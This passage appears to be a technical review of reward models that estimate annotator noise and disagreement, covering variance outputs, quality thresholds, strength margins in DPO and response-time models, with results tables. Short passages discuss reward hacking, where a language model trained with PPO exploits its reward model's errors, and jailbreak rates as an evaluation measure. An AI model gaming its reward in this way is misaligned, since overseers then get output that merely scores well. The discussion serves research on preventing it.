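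For language models, best-of-three choices could reveal which pairs of responses to a prompt are noisier than others. They can't reveal the separate factor for each prompt, because doubling all the values and standard deviations on one prompt doesn't change its rankings either. They also don't separate error from taste if each person answers only once, so C's large standard deviation could mean that people find C hard to judge or that they consistently disagree about it.

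### Other information that can help

Several other kinds of information can help separate reward gaps, noise and taste. For example, if rewards and noise scales double while a quality threshold stays fixed, the share of people who judge a response to be above the threshold can change.

| Extra information | What it can help to determine | Studied by |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-three choices, together with pairwise choices | Relative noise of pairs on the same prompt | Cherapanamjeri and colleagues |
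| Comparisons with a known true gap | Noise on those comparisons | Shubatt and Yang |
| Judgments of single responses against two quality thresholds | Mean reward and noise of each response | Fang and colleagues |
| Known strength margins | Noise scale of a prompt, under certain conditions | Khorasani and colleagues |
| Response times | Size of the gap | Xing |
| Annotators' backgrounds | Differences between annotators | Liu, Lu and Sun |
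| Examples that users name as reliable | Where noise is low | Sinaga and colleagues |

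## How can a reward model estimate a noise level for each response, and how is it used?

A reward model can represent unequal noise by estimating both the reward of each response and how much people's judgments of that response vary. Pairwise labels alone don't determine both estimates, so the meaning of the second depends on what else goes into training. So far, the main use of the second estimate has been to choose responses cautiously.

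### A reward model with two outputs

Fang and colleagues replace a language model's output layer with two new layers rather than the usual one. One produces the mean reward $r$ of a response, and the other produces the reward's variance $s^2$, using a function that keeps it positive. To predict the share $p$ of people who will choose response A over response B, the model processes both responses and applies Thurstone's formula, which divides the gap $r_A - r_B$ by $\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}$.

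Training compares $p$ with the soft label $c$, the fraction of annotators who chose A, and adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$-\big[c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\big],$$

which is lowest when $p = c$.

Suppose three of four annotators choose A, but the model gives A a 90% chance of being chosen. Lowering that to 75% requires cutting the ratio of reward gap to noise from 1.28 to 0.67. The model can shrink the gap by about half, nearly double both standard deviations, or do some of each, and the loss on this pair is the same in every case. A Bradley-Terry model can only shrink the gap, and Fang and colleagues found that theirs learned smaller gaps from soft labels than from majority winners.

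A pair also provides no information about the variances when annotators split evenly on it and the model predicts no reward gap. Even an informative pair constrains only the sum of its two variances. For example, standard deviations of 2 for A and 1 for B give the same prediction as 1 for A and 2 for B, but a rule that penalizes variance would favour B in the first case and A in the second. The model can tell these cases apart only by generalizing from other pairs that contain similar responses.

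### Origins in hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposed this kind of model to deal with "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context includes the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and random errors in judgment, so the variance covers differences in taste as well as noise.

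In one simulation, each option had a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 always had reward $a$. The rest had reward $2a$ half the time and 0 otherwise, so their average reward was also $a$. The option at 0.7 wins about 80% of its comparisons on average and the one at 0.9 wins about 50%, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks the option at 0.7 higher even though its average reward is lower. The mean-and-variance model correctly gave high variances to options above 0.8. It could learn this from pairwise labels because each option was compared with many others, which is rarely true of a chatbot's responses.

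Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models on a data set in which annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half. The models' input didn't indicate which instruction applied. To measure the effect of this missing information, they calculated the share of the variation in reward that the text explained. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness pairs and 0.53 for one trained on both. Multiplying all rewards and standard deviations by the same factor would not change these shares, but using a different factor for each prompt could.

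They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate in the table is the share of these prompts on which the reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one. The cautious versions scored each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted rewards instead of the mean. The categorical model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced reward values, so its distribution doesn't have to be bell-shaped.

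| Reward model, trained on combined data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without caution, both new models did worse than the standard one. Caution helped because harmful responses tended to be good by one criterion and bad by the other, so their predicted rewards were spread widely. This spread came from two conflicting objectives, so the experiment provides little evidence about spread caused by annotators' errors.

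### Detecting pairs on which annotators diverge

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify pairs on which annotators disagree. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each. Their mean-and-variance model uses the strength of each preference as well as the winner. It predicts a tie if the rewards sampled for the two responses differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if they differ by more. It is trained to match its predicted share of each verdict to the annotators' verdicts. The model also allows the judgments of the two responses to be correlated, and the researchers assumed that this correlation is higher when more annotators called a tie.

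These cut-offs make the noise scale easier to determine. If the difference has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, or mean 2 and standard deviation 2, A scores higher 84% of the time. But the model predicts 24% ties in the first case and 12% in the second.

The model flags a pair as divisive when the size of the gap minus a multiple of the two standard deviations is low. Single-score models can only flag pairs with small gaps. The detection score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen non-divisive pair, so random guessing would score 0.5.

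| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winner only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
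| Classifier for scores of 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than chance at detecting divisive pairs, even when trained on every vote. This may be because a small predicted gap can also indicate a tie, and annotators may all agree that two responses are tied. The full mean-and-variance model detected divisive pairs better without losing accuracy, but its score of 0.615 is still weak. A developer who removed the pairs it flagged would also remove many on which annotators agreed.

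The version trained only on winners was close to chance at predicting preferences. Thurstone's formula is probably not the cause, since Fang and colleagues used the same formula with soft labels and got results close to Bradley-Terry's on other benchmarks.

The classifier was the best detector on HelpSteer2, where annotators score each response separately. It flags a response when it assigns high probability to both the lowest and the highest score. A normal distribution can't represent such a split. If half of the raters give a response 1 and half give it 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation puts about a fifth of the ratings between 2.5 and 3.5, where there are none. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings often form clusters or opposite camps, and that its model predicts several peaks more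 often for responses on which raters disagree more.

Zhang and colleagues also used the classifier to audit WildBench, a benchmark on which a language model grades responses. They read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the grader preferred compliance every time. In 8, the request was underspecified. The classifier is too weak to settle whether any given pair is divisive, but it found prompts worth reviewing by hand.

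### How two thresholds fix the mean and the variance

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with judgments of single responses. Choose two quality thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that a response's perceived reward exceeds each. If perceived rewards are normally distributed with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$q_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_1}{s}\right), \qquad q_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_2}{s}\right).$$

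Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which the cumulative normal distribution equals $q_1$ and $q_2$. Then $r - \tau_1 = s z_1$ and $r - \tau_2 = s z_2$. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $r$:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and the response exceeds them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.50, respectively. Since $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$ and $\Phi(0) = 0.50$, we have $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$. The standard deviation is therefore 2/1 = 2, and the mean is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1.

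Doubling the mean and the standard deviation now changes the probabilities. With mean 2 and standard deviation 4, the response would exceed the two thresholds with probabilities 0.77 and 0.60. One threshold would not be enough, because a response that exceeds it half the time has its mean at the threshold but could have any standard deviation. If both thresholds represent the same quality on every prompt, they also rule out rescaling each prompt by a separate factor, which pairwise and best-of-three choices allow.

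Each response has only one label, which places it below both thresholds, between them or above both, so the model must estimate the probabilities from the labels of responses it treats as similar. Its total loss is the preference loss plus 0.1 times a loss for the threshold labels.

Fang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true means and standard deviations if both kinds of label come from the same perceived rewards. Convergence can be very slow, since the error shrinks like $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller of the two data sets, $\alpha$ measures how smoothly reward and noise vary, and $d$ is the number of features that represent the text. With $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 10$, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. Language models use hundreds or thousands of features, so the theorem shows that the method can work in principle but does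 little to show that it works with data sets of ordinary size.

In a simulation with known rewards and noise, the model with thresholds recovered both. It still outperformed the version without thresholds with up to 40% of the threshold labels corrupted.

### Results with threshold labels

Existing preference data sets have few labels of this kind, so Fang and colleagues generated them automatically. In one version, a reward model from Skywork scored every response. In two others, the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Instruction following and factual correctness each made up 25% of the total score, completeness 20%, and clarity, conciseness and safety 10% each. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores in the training set.

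The preference labels came from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The "annotators" in PersonalLLM are ten reward models, so their disagreement isn't human disagreement. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each side and dropped evenly split pairs, which removes many of the pairs where noise or differences in taste are likely to be greatest.

The baselines were a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels, another trained on majority winners, and a mean-and-variance model without thresholds. The table gives the accuracy of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

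| Training data | Size | Bradley-Terry, soft | Bradley-Terry, majority | Mean and variance | With thresholds: Skywork | With thresholds: Pro | With thresholds: Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| MultiPref | 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
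| HelpSteer2 | 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

Without thresholds, predicting a variance sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Adding thresholds usually helped, and the gain was largest on MultiPref, where the small Bradley-Terry model with soft labels had scored below chance. The gains were much smaller on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, where the best model with thresholds beat the best baseline by at most 1.4 percentage points in the same six settings.

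Part of the improvement may come from learning from a better model. Skywork's reward model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, far above any of the baselines, and its threshold labels carry some of its information about quality, which the baselines didn't have. A fair control would train a model with equal noise on the same threshold labels, but Fang and colleagues don't report one. Copying can't explain all of the improvement, because the two 8-billion-parameter models trained with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's labels scored 83.1% and 87.6%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 81.7% by itself.

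Fang and colleagues also tested the 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref in best-of-N selection. A small language model wrote 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and each reward model picked the best of the first N. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, then graded the chosen responses. The models with thresholds picked responses with higher grades than all the baselines did, and the Skywork version did best.

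They then tried a cautious score,

$$r + \Phi^{-1}(q)\,s,$$

which is the $q$-th quantile of the predicted rewards. At $q = 0.1$ it equals the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. Lower quantiles led to better choices.

In reinforcement learning with PPO, a common training algorithm, scores under UltraRM quickly fell for language models trained with the majority-label Bradley-Terry model or the mean-and-variance model without thresholds. Scores stayed stable for those trained with thresholds. A quick drop in score is a sign of reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in its reward model. As in the best-of-N test, another reward model scored the results, so we don't know whether people would have preferred them.

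### Do thresholds from another model measure human noise?

Fang and colleagues' derivation assumes that people's perceptions of a response vary, so it sometimes exceeds a threshold and sometimes doesn't. The simulation met this assumption by drawing the threshold labels at random from each response's noise. But a reward model gives a response the same score every time, and the DeepSeek models ran on a setting that removes nearly all randomness, so each response stays on the same side of a threshold.

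If the new reward model could predict the scorer perfectly, the threshold loss would push the model's standard deviations towards zero, however much people disagreed. The standard deviations stay above zero partly because the model's predictions are imperfect. Suppose that among responses the new model cannot distinguish, 84% score above −1 and 50% score above 1. By the earlier calculation, the threshold labels then imply a standard deviation of 2. This measures how much the scores vary across those responses, and human annotators could still all agree about each one.

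Borrowed thresholds could still help indirectly. If the scorer's labels determine the mean rewards, we know the gaps between them and can use the human votes to estimate the noise at each gap. That estimate is only as reliable as the scorer's gaps. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier Skywork reward model as a Bradley-Terry model. If the newer Skywork model also assumes equal noise, its scores have already shrunk on prompts where human labels are noisy, and a model trained on its labels will have the same distortion it was supposed to remove.

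Fang and colleagues found that the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without thresholds and less so with them. They interpret the weaker correlation as a separation of quality from uncertainty. It is compatible with that interpretation, but it doesn't show that the standard deviations match human noise. Comparing the standard deviations with repeated human judgments of the same responses could test whether they do.

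Several people could also judge each response against the thresholds. But a generous annotator will put more responses above both thresholds than a strict one, even if the two would always prefer the same response in a comparison. Differences in generosity largely cancel when one annotator compares two responses, so a standard deviation estimated from thresholds would overstate the noise in pairwise labels. Measuring generosity separately would require each annotator to judge many responses.

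### A noise level for each annotator

In the model of Liu, Lu and Sun, the multiplier on the reward gap depends on the annotator instead of the response:

$$m(x) = \psi_0(x) + \gamma^\top \psi(x),$$

where $x$ describes the annotator's background, $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known functions of it, and $\gamma$ is a list of weights to estimate. A larger multiplier means less noise. Without $\psi_0$, doubling every weight in $\gamma$ and halving every reward would leave all choice probabilities unchanged. The coefficient of $\psi_0$ is fixed at 1, so it can't double with the others, and this sets the unit for the rewards. It amounts to a choice of one factor for all the data, which is harmless. The separate factor for each prompt doesn't arise only because the model assumes that noise never depends on the prompt.

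Estimating rewards and weights together is difficult because the loss can have several local minima. But with either held fixed, the loss is convex in the other, so any local minimum is also a global one. The algorithm alternates between a small step to improve the rewards and a small step to improve the weights. (The published update formulas omit $\psi_0$, presumably by mistake.) Liu, Lu and Sun prove that the algorithm converges if the starting values are close enough to the truth and the two sets of estimates don't interact too strongly. The remaining squared error is proportional to $1/n$ for $n$ labels.

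A test of the method on 42,306 pairs from PRISM used 38 features of the annotators' backgrounds. Multipliers were 0.283 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, and 0.203 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models. Fluency in English made almost no difference (0.009). The 95% intervals are narrow (0.277 to 0.289 for the age group), but they are valid only if the model's assumptions hold. Because all annotators share one reward function, a group that consistently wants something different from the majority will look unreliable. The age effect could also reflect what people of different ages chose to talk about.

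The same theory gives a confidence interval for each reward, which Liu, Lu and Sun use to choose among responses. Instead of the highest estimated reward, their rule picks the highest lower confidence bound,

$$\hat r(y) - k \cdot \mathrm{SE}(y),$$

where $\mathrm{SE}(y)$ is the standard error of the estimated reward and $k$ sets the confidence level. For each of 805 prompts they generated 128 responses, applied the rule to sets of different sizes and graded the selected responses with another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B.

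| Responses to choose from | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The cautious rule won every time, but by only about 1 or 2%. It was also added to three other selection methods, and it won 17 of the 20 comparisons overall. The comparisons share the same prompts and have no published error bars, so the 17 wins are weaker evidence than they seem. The values in both columns also fall steeply after 40 responses. With more candidates, the rules increasingly picked responses that the reward model overrated, and the confidence bounds did little to prevent this.

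### Judgment noise and model uncertainty

The standard error in this rule describes the reward model's uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The standard deviation in a mean-and-variance model describes judgment noise, which is a property of the people making the comparisons and would remain even with unlimited data. (Many papers call model uncertainty "epistemic" and noise in the data "aleatoric".) With thousands of votes on a pair, model uncertainty can be tiny even when the judgments are very noisy. If a response is unlike anything in the training data, the reward model's score may be very wrong even if people would agree perfectly about the response.

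*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate model uncertainty. One trains several reward models, or several output layers, from different starting points and measures how much their scores differ. Another keeps a single output layer and calculates which weights are plausible given the data, so uncertainty is large for responses whose features were rare in training. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. The study measured accuracy and calibration but didn't test whether the estimates improve a language model trained with them.

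Picking the response with the highest score favours overestimates, so the model's uncertainty matters for selection. Suppose 64 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.3 too high on average, and if some responses have larger errors than others, the top-scoring response will usually be one of those. Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from each score counteracts this. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does so with a penalty that grows as a response becomes less typical of the language model's output.

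Judgment noise doesn't have this effect once the mean rewards are known. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose people rate responses directly. Response A's ratings have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while Response B's have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A's ratings may vary more because it contains a long argument that is hard to check. Each lower bound in the table is the mean minus 1.28 standard errors.

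| Selection rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| 10th percentile of judgments | −1.56 | −0.14 | B |
| Lower bound after 4 ratings each | −0.28 | 0.18 | B |
| Lower bound after 10,000 ratings each | 0.97 | 0.49 | A |

The percentile rule rejects A, the better response, however much data there is, because A is hard to judge. A language model trained with this rule would learn to write responses that annotators find easy to assess. The lower bound also leads to rejecting A at first, because noisy ratings leave more uncertainty about its mean, but this effect disappears as ratings accumulate. A cautious rule should therefore penalize model uncertainty, which already accounts correctly for judgment noise.

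The exception is when the spread reflects real differences in value. If A delights half of its users and harms the rest, a developer may reasonably prefer B even with perfect knowledge of both. The jailbreak experiment was such a case, because the low end of the distribution represented actual harm. Deciding how much average benefit to give up for the worst-off users is then a value judgment, and a developer can't make it from a variance that mixes differences in taste with error.

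*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures model uncertainty by the spread between several models' estimates and annotation noise by the variance of repeated annotations, and penalizes both. The argument for penalizing annotation noise is that rewards are more likely to be wrong where annotations vary. This is plausible if the reward model wrongly assumes equal noise for all responses, but correcting that assumption would address the cause.

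Some methods use predicted variance as a substitute for model uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses predicted means and variances to keep a language model away from responses that the reward model can't score confidently, but nothing in its training makes the variance rise on unfamiliar responses. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), methods that estimate model uncertainty are therefore generally more robust on such responses. Fang and colleagues' success with low quantiles may be a partial exception. Their threshold labels came from a fixed scorer, so a high standard deviation may indicate that the reward model can't predict the scorer well. Penalizing that would be sensible even if it has little to do with human noise.

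Neither penalty protects against mistakes that annotators share, such as rewarding irrelevant citations. Annotators who make the same mistake agree with each other, so the estimated noise stays low, and with enough votes the model's uncertainty stays low too.

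## What do strength ratings and response times add?

Strength ratings record how strongly an annotator preferred one response, and response times record how long they took to decide. Both are easy to collect. They can differ between comparisons with the same choice rate, so they can help separate the reward gap from the noise, which choices alone can't do.

### What a strength rating adds

Imagine that annotators perceive the true gap plus a random error, and call a response "much better" when the perceived difference exceeds 2 points. A gap of 1 with noise scale 1 then produces the same choices as a gap of 4 with noise scale 4, but different ratings:

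| Gap | Noise scale | Choose the better response | Call the better response "much better" | Call the worse response "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 73% | 62% | 18% |

The 2-point cut-off acts as a fixed unit, much as quality thresholds do for judgments of single responses. But annotators might not keep it fixed. If they use an 8-point cut-off on the noisier prompt, the two rows become identical. Khorasani and colleagues point out that if cut-offs vary freely between prompts, they can absorb any change in the noise scale.

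Strong ratings in this example are more reliable than weak ones. On the quieter prompt, 85% of "much better" ratings favour the better response, compared with 68% of the weaker ratings. On the noisier prompt, the figures are 77% and 56%. But annotators give far more strong ratings on the noisier prompt, so a strong rating doesn't show that the comparison was easy.

People also use rating scales differently, and one annotator's "slightly better" may be another's "much better". In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people interpret identical questions differently. The average rating can therefore depend heavily on who the annotators are. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from human feedback data, mean ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point scale,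 and the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

### Two ways to combine a margin with a noise scale

Khorasani and colleagues use strength ratings to modify DPO. Standard DPO trains the language model to give the chosen response a higher implied reward than the rejected one. Their version adds a margin $m$ by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's, and this margin grows with the strength of the rating. In their main experiments, $m$ is 1, 2 or 3 points for the three levels of strength. They also give each prompt its own noise scale $s$.

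If $g$ is the gap between the implied rewards of the two responses, there are two natural ways to combine these quantities into a score $z$:

$$z_{\text{outside}} = \frac{g}{s} - m, \qquad z_{\text{inside}} = \frac{g-m}{s}.$$

Training minimizes $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is large when the score $z$ is negative. Khorasani and colleagues call the two versions "advantage-only" and "whole-residual". The names "margin outside" and "margin inside" are easier to remember because they show whether the margin is divided by the noise scale.

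The table covers a case where an annotator rated a response "much better", which sets the margin to 3, and the language model currently gives that response a lead of 4. The "push" is how fast the loss falls as the lead grows.

| Noise scale | Lead needed, margin outside | Score | Push | Lead needed, margin inside | Score | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 0.24 |
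| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.27 | 3 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | 0.37 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

On the noisiest prompt, the margin-outside version doubles the target lead from 3 to 6, while the margin-inside version keeps it at 3. The margin-outside version also pushes the model more strongly toward its target.

Which formula makes more sense depends on what annotators mean by "much better". If they mean a fixed difference in quality, the margin is in units of reward and belongs inside the division. If they mean that the difference is large relative to their own uncertainty, the margin is in units of noise and belongs outside. The ratings in HelpSteer3 can't settle this, because nobody knows the true gaps or noise scales. Both formulas only use the rating to set a target, whereas a full model of how people give ratings would assign a probability to each possible rating.

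With no margin, both versions divide the gap by the noise scale. If the scale is correct, this removes the distortion described earlier, in which equal-noise training shrinks rewards on noisy prompts.

### Learning a scale for each prompt

Most prompts in the training data have only one pair of responses, so Khorasani and colleagues can't estimate each prompt's scale separately. Instead, they train a small network to predict the scale from the prompt.

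They first split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot language models, each on four of the groups, with margins but with every noise scale set to 1. Each pilot then scores the pairs in the group it wasn't trained on, which gives a gap $g$ for every pair. Next, the scale network learns the scales that minimize the margin-inside loss on these gaps. They then freeze the scales and train the final language model. Training the pilots takes extra compute, but the pilots and the scale network can be discarded afterwards.

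The network's scales must also lie between 0.5 and 2 and have a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts, and a penalty discourages departures from 1. An earlier version learned the scales and the language model together without the constraint on the mean. Its scales averaged 1.99, because most gaps fell short of their margins and dividing a shortfall by a larger number reduces the loss.

The same effect determines what the fitted scale measures. A larger scale lowers the loss when the pilot's gap falls short of the margin, and a smaller one does so when the gap exceeds it. If annotators call a response "much better" and the pilot gives it a lead of only 1, the pair raises the fitted scale. The annotators may have been unreliable, but the pilot may also not have learned enough about the subject. The main method never uses the spread of individual annotators' votes, which would be more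 direct evidence of noise.

Response length can also distort the scale. An implied reward adds up log-probability ratios over all the tokens (roughly, words) in a response, so long responses tend to produce larger gaps. Khorasani and colleagues construct two prompts with equal margins, equal average response length and equal preferences per token, yet the prompt whose responses vary more in length gets the larger scale. Their best method therefore divides each response's total by its number of tokens, both when fitting the scale and when training the final model.

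### When margins determine the scale

Khorasani and colleagues also prove when known margins are enough to determine a prompt's noise scale. The idea is easiest to see with three responses, A, B and C, and the margin-inside formula. Adding the scores for A over B and B over C, and subtracting the score for A over C, cancels all the rewards:

$$z_{AB} + z_{BC} - z_{AC} = -\frac{m_{AB} + m_{BC} - m_{AC}}{s}.$$

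With margins of 1, 1 and 3, the right-hand side is $1/s$, so if the scores on the left add up to 0.5, the noise scale $s$ must be 2. With margins of 1, 1 and 2, the right-hand side is zero for every $s$, so the scores don't determine the noise scale.

In general, the scale is identifiable unless each response can be assigned a number so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared. When such numbers exist, a change in the rewards can always compensate for a change in the scale. For example, margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C do not identify the scale, because A, B and C could have the numbers 2, 1 and 0. A single comparison of two different responses never identifies the scale, but two comparisons of the same pair with different margins are enough.

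The theorem has little bearing on the experiments. It assumes the scores $z$ are known, but real data contain only choices and ratings. Its condition on the margins also holds for only 12 of the 22,756 training prompts in HelpSteer3, and for none in HelpSteer2, if we ignore a few records that compare a response with itself. The fitted scales therefore depend on the assumption that similar prompts have similar scales.

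### How much the learned scale helps

The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on HelpSteer3. A Skywork reward model compared each method's responses with those of standard DPO on 800 prompts. On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, GPT-4.1 compared each method's responses with GPT-4-Turbo's, with win rates adjusted for length. The SimPO baseline uses a response's average log-probability per token as its reward and applies the same margin to every pair.

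| Method | Divides by length | Learned scale | Wins against DPO | Wins on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| SimPO | Yes | No | 58.9% | 15.3% |
| DPO with strength margins | No | No | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| Margin outside | No | Yes | 53.3% | 15.8% |
| Margin inside | No | Yes | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| Strength margins, length-normalized | Yes | No | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Margin inside, length-normalized | Yes | Yes | 65.3% | 21.6% |

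Adding length normalization alone to DPO with strength margins raised the win rate against DPO by about 2 points, and adding only the learned scale, with the margin inside, raised it by about 1. Adding both raised it by more than 10. We can't neatly divide this gain between the two, because the scale seems to help mainly when length is normalized. The cleanest test of the scale compares the two length-normalized versions directly, and the one with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%).

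These intervals cover only the choice of test prompts. Each method was trained only once, so some of the difference could come from luck in training. The margin-inside model without length normalization used scales from pilot runs of a smaller model, which makes it a weaker comparison. On HelpSteer2, with 224 test prompts and a 1-billion-parameter model, the full method beat DPO 64.7% of the time and SimPO beat DPO 63.0% of the time, not a clear difference.

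Khorasani and colleagues warn that the learned scale may not measure annotation noise, and one of their experiments supports this. They trained another version of the network to predict how widely annotators' ratings of a pair were spread. On prompts it hadn't seen, its predictions barely correlated with the actual spread (0.015). This may be partly because HelpSteer3's filter had already removed most of the disagreement. A small language model trained with the learned scales still beat DPO on 56% of 400 prompts and 54% of another 800, so a scale can be useful in training even if it doesn't measure how noisy the annotators are.

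### Why larger differences lead to faster choices

Response times could provide evidence about the gap without extra work from annotators. Psychologists usually explain response times with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence about two options until there is enough to choose one. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) calls it the most important model in the literature on choices and response times.

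We can picture the evidence as a running total that starts at zero. It drifts towards the better option at an average rate $v$, with random fluctuations of size $\omega$. The person chooses A when the total reaches $a$ and B when it reaches $-a$. If the options seem very different, the drift is fast, so the total soon reaches a boundary, usually the right one. If they seem similar, the drift is slow, so the total takes longer and may reach either boundary.

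When A is better, the chance of choosing it and the mean time to decide are

$$P = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2av}{\omega^2}\right), \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{\omega^2}\right).$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the drift in place of the reward gap. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this link to train reward models on both choices and response times.

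The two measurements can be combined to find the drift. When the person decides, the total is either $a$ or $-a$, so on average it is $a(2P-1)$. It must also equal the drift multiplied by the mean time, because the random fluctuations average out. Therefore

$$\frac{v}{a} = \frac{2P-1}{T}.$$

The size of the fluctuations cancels out of this ratio, so if everyone uses the same boundary, the ratio gives the drift on each comparison up to a common factor. The table applies the formulas to five cases, with time in arbitrary units.

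| Case | Drift | Boundary | Fluctuations | Choose the better option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, easy to see | 2 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Small gap, easy to see | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Large gap, erratic evidence | 2 | 1 | 2 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Large gap, hasty annotator | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 73% | 0.06 |
| Large gap, hard to see | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |

The last four cases have the same choice rate. Response times distinguish a small reward gap from erratic evidence and from haste, but, at least in the simplest version of the model, not from a large gap that is hard to see. The drift is the reward gap multiplied by how quickly the person picks up on it. If the gap is large because one response contains a subtle error that takes a long time to find, the drift is still small, and the annotator behaves exactly as if the responses were nearly equal. This may be the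 most important case for language models.

Response times are more useful when nearly everyone agrees. If the drift doubles from 2 to 4, the choice rate rises only from 98% to almost 100%, and measuring that change would take a great many votes. The mean response time falls from 0.48 to 0.25, which is much easier to detect.

### Response times when people differ

*Preference Learning with Response Time* assumes that all annotators have the same reward function. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead gives each annotator their own drift and tries to estimate the average.

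The average drift can favour one option even when most votes go to the other. For example, 70% of people might prefer A with a drift of 1 while 30% prefer B with a drift of 3. With the boundary at ½ and fluctuations of size 1, A gets 53% of the votes, but the average drift favours B by 0.2. Response times provide evidence of this, because the people who prefer B decide faster. However, dividing the pooled average choice by the pooled average time still favours A, because it gives less weight to people who decide quickly. An estimator for a mixed population has to correct for this weighting.

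*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that infer a new person's preferences from a few examples in the prompt. It proves that choices alone aren't enough to do this for every possible reward function, and that adding response times removes this limitation. The proof assumes a drift-diffusion model whose boundaries are known and the same for everyone.

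### A task with known gaps

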